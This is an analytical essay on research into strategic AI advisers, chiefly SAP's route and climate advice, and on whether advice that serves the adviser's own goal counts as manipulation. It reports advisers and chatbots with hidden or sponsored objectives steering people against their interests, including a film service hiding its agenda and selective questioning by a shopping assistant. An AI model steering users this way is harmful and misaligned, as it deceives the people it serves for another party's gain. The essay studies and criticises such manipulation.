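According to the 2012 paper, one advantage of SAP's strategy is that it does not depend on the agent's history with the driver. Yet this example looks like a favour on the first morning and a request for one in return on the second, and the paper's wording suggests the same. It says SAP "reasoned" that the first recommendation could lower its future costs, and describes the second acceptance as "confirming the agent's reasoning".

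The fixed weight is enough to explain the first recommendation. The papers don't identify the set of roads, but with the averages and the weight of 0.58 from the main experiment, the two roads score:

- 43 minutes and 3 litres: 0.42 × 43/68 + 0.58 × 3/5.6 = 0.576
- 18 minutes and 4.19 litres: 0.42 × 18/68 + 0.58 × 4.19/5.6 = 0.545

The second road has the lower score, so SAP recommends it. It would have made the same recommendation on the driver's first day or her last, whether or not she had ever followed its advice. The second morning's recommendation also depended only on that morning's roads. The researchers did all the reasoning about future costs beforehand, when they used simulated drivers to choose the weight. One acceptance doesn't confirm much either, since drivers accepted about half of this adviser's recommendations anyway. The journal version keeps the example but drops both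 phrases.

### Climate control

Azaria and colleagues added a second game to the journal version, in which 272 people set the air conditioning of an imaginary electric car. Each round, they saw how hot the car was and chose a power level from 1 to 10. Their score was twice their comfort level (0 to 10) minus the power level. The adviser's goal was to keep the power level low.

Here people can follow advice partway. Someone who would have chosen level 6 might respond to a recommendation of 3 by choosing 5. The group's model therefore includes a measure of trust, which compares the remembered cost of following the advice (F) with that of not following it (N):

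trust = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(N − F)))

If the two costs are equal, trust is 0.5. If following the advice has cost 2 points less, trust is 0.88, and if it has cost 2 points more, trust is 0.12. The model then makes power levels near the recommended one more attractive, especially when trust is high. Trust here measures only how well following the advice has worked, not anything about the adviser's motives.

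The best version of the model, which also allowed for people gradually learning how comfortable each setting would be, had an error score of 677.3. The commuting model, applied unchanged, scored 863.8, worse than a model in which people ignored the advice (830.6). The general method carried over to the new game, but it needed a different model of the person.

The game was small enough for a proper planner, though only after the group simplified the model of the person and rounded the remembered costs. That left 9,600 possible situations, which took about 12 hours to solve. The results were:

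| Advice | Subjects | Power level | Comfort | Person's score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 57 | 5.202 | 8.744 | 12.289 | – |
| Person-first | 58 | 5.197 | 8.933 | 12.67 | 36.7% |
| Adviser-first | 47 | 4.437 | 7.843 | 11.264 | 19.5% |
| Planner | 55 | 4.361 | 7.996 | 11.652 | 33.8% |
| SAP | 55 | 3.952 | 7.466 | 11.02 | 34.5% |

SAP reduced the power level by 24% compared with no advice, significantly more than any other adviser. Its users also had the lowest score of the five groups, 10% lower than people who got no advice. They did worse than people whose adviser always recommended level 1, because those people mostly ignored the advice. Yet people followed SAP's exact recommendation almost as often as they followed person-first advice, so a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that advice is good for the person.

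Azaria and colleagues attribute the planner's loss to a fixed weight to the simplifications, and add that a planner relies heavily on a model of people that is never exact, whereas SAP uses the model only as a guide. A later experiment supports the second explanation. In Shapira and Azaria (2021), *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem*, a person and a program meet head-on on a road with room for one. A program that maximised a weighted sum of both sides' scores earned more for itself than one that planned for its own score alone. The game involved no advice, so the program had no trust in its advice to preserve. Shapira and Azaria's explanation is that people tend to depart from the model in ways that benefit themselves, and a program that gives weight to their interests already allows for this. Some of SAP's success may have the same cause.

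### A real car

In both games, the researchers had written the person's scoring rule themselves, so SAP could calculate exactly what each option was worth to her. A real car has no such rule for its driver's comfort. Rosenfeld, Azaria and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Advice in Automobile Climate Control Systems*, tested SAP without one, using a Chevrolet Volt parked in a garage at 35 to 37 degrees Celsius. Each of 45 people spent three ten-minute sessions in the car playing a bus-driving game on a phone. From time to time, a button offered an energy-saving setting. Participants who pressed it had ten seconds to reject the new setting before it became permanent.

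Since SAP could not observe comfort, the researchers replaced it in the formula with the estimated probability that the driver would accept the advice. They compared this version with no advice and with a new planner called MACS, which took account of how often the driver had accepted advice so far. (Azaria and colleagues warn in the journal paper that adjusting SAP's weight in response to acceptance "may cause a user to feel manipulated".)

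Drivers advised by MACS used 33% less energy than drivers with no advice. Drivers advised by SAP used 5% less, not a significant difference. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts the earlier result. Each group had only 15 people, but the gap between the two advisers was large and significant.

SAP's recommendations seem to have been too demanding. They would have cut energy use by 34% on average, against 23% for MACS. Drivers clicked on 67% of SAP's offers in the first session but only 59% in the third, while the share for MACS stayed between 82% and 85%. The researchers had seen something similar when they collected their training data from 38 other drivers. One simple adviser proposed savings of 37% on average, and its acceptance rate fell from 57% in the first session to 10% in the third. Another proposed savings of 17%, and its acceptance rate stayed between 41% and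 49%.

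## When strategic advice becomes manipulation

Drivers in the parked Volt accepted fewer offers when the offers required too much of them. But in the group's simulated games, many people kept following advice that didn't help them or left them worse off. The table shows how people did with no advice, with advice that put them first, and with the adviser that best served its own goal.

| Game | No advice | Person-first advice | Most successful adviser | Adviser's saving against no advice |
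|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute (minutes) | 64 | 56.6 | 64.8 (SAP) | 18% less fuel |
| Maze (steps) | 142.75 | 130.85 | 142.33 (UMPA) | 13% lower cost |
| Climate control (points, more is better) | 12.29 | 12.67 | 11.02 (SAP) | 24% lower power level |

The advisers kept almost all the benefit of what they knew in both the commute and the maze. Traffic data could have saved a driver 7.4 minutes a trip, and computing power could have saved a maze solver about 12 steps, but people did about as well as they would have on their own. In the toll-road example, true reports also brought the company customers without benefiting the driver.

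The results were worse for climate control. People could see how hot the car was, so even person-first advice could add only 0.38 points to what they scored alone, while SAP lowered their score by 1.27 points.

In the journal paper, Azaria and colleagues write that their commuting adviser changes people's choices "such that both will benefit". This is true of the less selfish SAP, with a weight of 0.29, whose drivers saved 7.4 minutes and 0.44 litres a trip compared with no advice. It isn't true of the version they recommend, with a weight of 0.58, at least by the measure they paid people for. The best defence of the claim is that real drivers buy their own fuel. With the more selfish SAP, drivers took 8.2 minutes longer and used 1.36 litres less than with person-first advice. If fuel costs $1 a litre, someone who values an hour at about $10 would break even. Azaria and colleagues similarly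 note that real drivers would often like to save fuel too. But the climate control score already included the person's own interest in saving power, and people still lost by that score.

### Four tests of manipulation

Advice can leave someone no better off without being manipulative. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds no agreed definition of manipulation but identifies four elements that definitions draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

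A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so improves its score. All of the group's advisers have this incentive, because their advice can affect their results only through what the person does next. But this test is easy to meet. Carroll and colleagues point out that a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without that incentive.

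Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The maze adviser qualifies because it predicts people's shortcuts before it recommends a path. SAP is harder to classify. One proposed test of intent is whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. SAP's formula would not change, but its designers would choose a different weight, as they did when they simulated a stricter driver. It would be strange if the advice were more innocent because the planning happened in the laboratory, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible whether or not the system has intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. Imputing intent is simple for Kraus's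 group, because its papers state the aim.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to influence them, and here the experiments differ a great deal:

- In the road game, the researchers told drivers exactly what the adviser wanted.
- In the maze, they told people that the advice also aimed to reduce colour changes, but not that each change counted as much as 15 steps.
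- They told commuters that the adviser's goal differed from theirs. The paper doesn't report telling them what the goal was or how much weight it had.
- The paper reports no such warning for climate control.
- The film service hid its agenda completely.

Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an attempt to influence her and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. They don't specify how much she has to know. A commuter who knows only that the adviser's goals differ from hers can be cautious, but she can't tell which recommendations to distrust.

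They cite a counterfactual definition of harm, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Whether advice harms someone then depends on what would have happened instead. Compared with no advice, SAP harmed people in the climate game and made almost no difference on the commute, but compared with person-first advice, it harmed people in both. Carroll and colleagues raise the same problem for recommender systems, where "no recommender" could mean random suggestions, a competitor's product or no platform at all. The fairest baseline is probably what the person could reasonably expect. Someone who installs a navigation app expects it to look for a fast road, so a driver who loses eight minutes every morning by following its advice has reason to complain, even if she would have been just as slow without it.

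By these tests, the film service is the clearest case of manipulation, although its harm was small. The commuting adviser is a doubtful case, because its users had a warning. The road game is a problem for any definition that requires secrecy, because the adviser benefited from drivers' dislike of traffic even though they knew its aim. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as an example of manipulation that need not be covert. The victim may recognize the guilt trip and still give in. An adviser that benefits from a known weakness may therefore be manipulative even if it tells people its goal.

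### Does the need for trust restrain the adviser?

Azaria and colleagues expected a longer relationship to make SAP less selfish, because it would lose more future fuel savings if the driver stopped listening to its advice. The reasoning is sound, but their model suggests that the effect is slow.

Older trips count for less in the model, so if following the advice takes a driver 5 minutes a day longer than another option, the gap between their remembered travel times is proportional to 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...). That sum is about 3.8 after 25 days and 6.1 after 250, so a relationship ten times as long makes the driver only about 60% more sensitive to the difference. The kind of driver seems to matter more than the length of the relationship, since simulating a stricter driver halved the best weight without changing the expected number of days.

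The argument also requires that the driver can see how the advice turned out, has some idea how the alternatives would have turned out, and can leave. Commuters saw results only for the road they took. In climate control, people saw their comfort and score after every round, along with their whole history, yet SAP's poor results for them hardly discouraged them. The real car is better evidence for the argument, because a driver who accepts too little cooling on a hot day can feel it.

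People in the two simulated games could ignore the advice, but they could not leave, and they received advice again every round for 25 rounds. The 2012 paper left for future work the options of switching the adviser off or hearing from other sources, such as a personal GPS or radio traffic reports. These options would probably restrain an adviser more than a longer relationship would. A rival's report shows the driver what she is missing, and if she switches the adviser off, it can no longer reduce her fuel use. But a company whose users have no good alternative would face neither threat.

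Carroll and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion about long relationships. They argue that optimising over a long horizon gives a system more opportunities to manipulate. For example, a recommender cannot get someone addicted in a single step but might do it over many. The group assumes that drivers have fixed tastes and remember their trips accurately, so the system can keep them only by giving them tolerable trips. A system that can also change what people want, or build a habit, can keep them without treating them well. SAP can only name a road, so the group's optimistic argument suits it better than it suits a social media feed.

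### Public goals and private ones

So far this section has treated the adviser's goal only as a burden on the person, but lower emissions and less drug resistance are public goods. Someone who thinks drivers harm everyone else may not mind if an adviser takes eight minutes of their time to reduce that harm.

The commuting results allow a rough test of this defence. Compared with person-first advice, the less selfish SAP saved 0.68 litres a trip without taking any more of drivers' time. Raising its weight from 0.29 to 0.58 saved another 0.68 litres but added 8.2 minutes, or about 12 minutes a litre. Only this second saving needs a defence, which requires someone to decide that a litre of fuel is worth 12 minutes of a driver's time. SAP's designers never asked whether it was.

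Pursuing a public goal doesn't require hiding it from the people who give something up for it, either. Commuters who knew that the adviser's goal differed from theirs still used 18% less fuel with SAP. The designers of a navigation app could tell drivers that it also tries to save fuel, and perhaps let them choose how much weight to give fuel.

The antibiotic example is harder. The system advises the doctor, but the advice hurts the patient, and only the doctor can stop listening to it. Doctors also owe patients a special loyalty. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) discusses how to build AI systems for people and companies with such obligations, known as fiduciary duties. It lists duties that earlier writers have proposed for AI assistants, including avoiding conflicts of interest and having transparent objective functions. SAP could easily make its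 objective function transparent by publishing its formula, but it could avoid a conflict of interest only with a weight of zero.

The method isn't limited to good causes. In an abstract of his doctoral work, Azaria (2012) gives the example of a traffic control system whose goal is to collect more in tolls. The same search for the best weight would work just as well there, and drivers couldn't tell from their travel times which goal the advice served.

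Kraus and her co-authors comment on manipulation only briefly in these papers. The maze paper calls its own advice both "manipulative" and mutually beneficial in the same sentence. The journal paper warns that people may "feel manipulated" by a weight that changes with how often they accept advice. That worry seems right, and the harm would not only be to their feelings, because an adviser that became more selfish towards people who accept readily would take the most from those who trust it most. Kraus's remark about maximising social welfare concerned a negotiating program, which people are unlikely to mistake for an adviser on their side.

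Her later work includes an adviser with no rival goal. Trabelsi, Shabat and colleagues (2023), in *Advice Provision in Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a program that helps remote drivers take over self-driving cars in difficult situations. It gives each possible action, such as braking or overtaking, a score for each of several goals and recommends the action with the highest weighted total:

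total = sum over goals of (weight of the goal × score of the action for that goal)

Avoiding collisions might have a weight of 1 and driving efficiently a weight of 0.7. The scores also account for how quickly each driver reacts. In a driving simulator, the advice reduced drivers' mental load and significantly reduced the number of red lights they ran.

Like SAP's, the remote-driving program's formula adds up weighted goals and recommends the option with the best total, but the two got their weights differently. An experienced driver proposed the weights for the remote-driving program, and the researchers checked them by driving in the simulator. SAP's weight came from a search for the value that made people most useful to the adviser. A good adviser has to weigh several goals all the time, so the weighing itself is not what makes advice manipulative.

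### Advisers that talk

SAP can influence a driver only by recommending a road, whereas a chatbot can also argue, flatter, leave things out and choose what to ask. Recent experiments suggest that these abilities make a chatbot much more effective at steering people toward a hidden goal.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss imaginary purchases or personal conflicts with a language model. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. One group talked to a neutral model that tried to help, a second to a model with a hidden objective of steering them to a harmful option, and a third to a model with the same objective and a list of psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the hidden objective and 28% with the neutral model.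 (The abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. The list of tactics barely changed these rates, so a company could get this effect just by giving the model the goal.

The choices were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money. More worryingly, 87% of those who discussed purchases with the first manipulative model found it helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one.

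Salvi and colleagues found something similar in their eBook experiment, where the choices were real. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to take sponsored books, 61% chose one and only 22% reported noticing any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, those figures fell to 41% and 15%, though people still chose sponsored books at nearly twice the rate they did with ordinary search. The results did not differ significantly between the five leading models tested, which came from different companies.

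This is a serious problem for the argument from trust. A chatbot designed to bring users back must, like SAP, balance immediate gain against the user's goodwill. But SAP can keep goodwill only by recommending better roads, whereas the chatbot can also keep it by persuading more discreetly. The need for trust discourages selfishness that people notice, but where they notice little, it may reward concealment instead of restraint. The incentive is clear, but both chatbot experiments consisted of single sessions, so nobody has yet shown this happening over a month of use.

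Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* for researchers in Kraus's own field, the community around AAMAS, the autonomous agents conference where the maze study appeared. They argue that designers should aim for "appropriate reliance, rather than maximum acceptance", meaning that people should follow a system when it deserves it and check or overrule it when it doesn't. They also warn that a system can change someone's decision by choosing which true facts to disclose, which is how the group's traffic centre worked. SAP's overall acceptance rate of 53% doesn't show whether drivers relied on it appropriately. Judging that would require knowing how often they followed it on mornings when it recommended their fastest road and how often on the others, but the papers don't report those rates separately.

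The law sets a higher threshold. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The film service might count as deceptive, but a slightly worse list of films is hardly significant harm, and one slow commute probably isn't either. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that small harms add up, as when people lose years to scrolling. Losing eight minutes a day over 250 working days adds up to about 33 hours a year, which is arguably significant. A chatbot that steers people into bad financial decisions fits the ban much more easily.

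One advantage SAP has over chatbots is that a number in its formula sets how selfish it is. Anyone who reads the formula can work out, before any driver uses SAP, how many minutes of a driver's time it will sacrifice to save a litre. A regulator could set a maximum weight and quickly check it. A chatbot's instructions may also be readable, but nobody can tell from "persuade the user" how far the model will go, and a model can learn to persuade without being instructed to. Carroll and colleagues note that systems trained to win human approval have an incentive to get it by any means that work.

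Even an unbiased formula might not prevent manipulation if the steering happens elsewhere. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks mostly about the features on which a sponsored product does well. The customer answers truthfully, and a recommender that has no information about the sponsorship then picks a product that suits her less well than another. An inspector who examined only the recommender would find nothing wrong. The study used simulated shoppers, so it shows that this steering is possible, but not how well it works on people.

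The group's experimental design is more useful here than its formula. Researchers can randomly assign people to a sponsored adviser, the same adviser without a sponsor, or no adviser, and compare how well they do by their own standards. This works for a chatbot as well as for SAP, and researchers don't need to find the weight inside the model.
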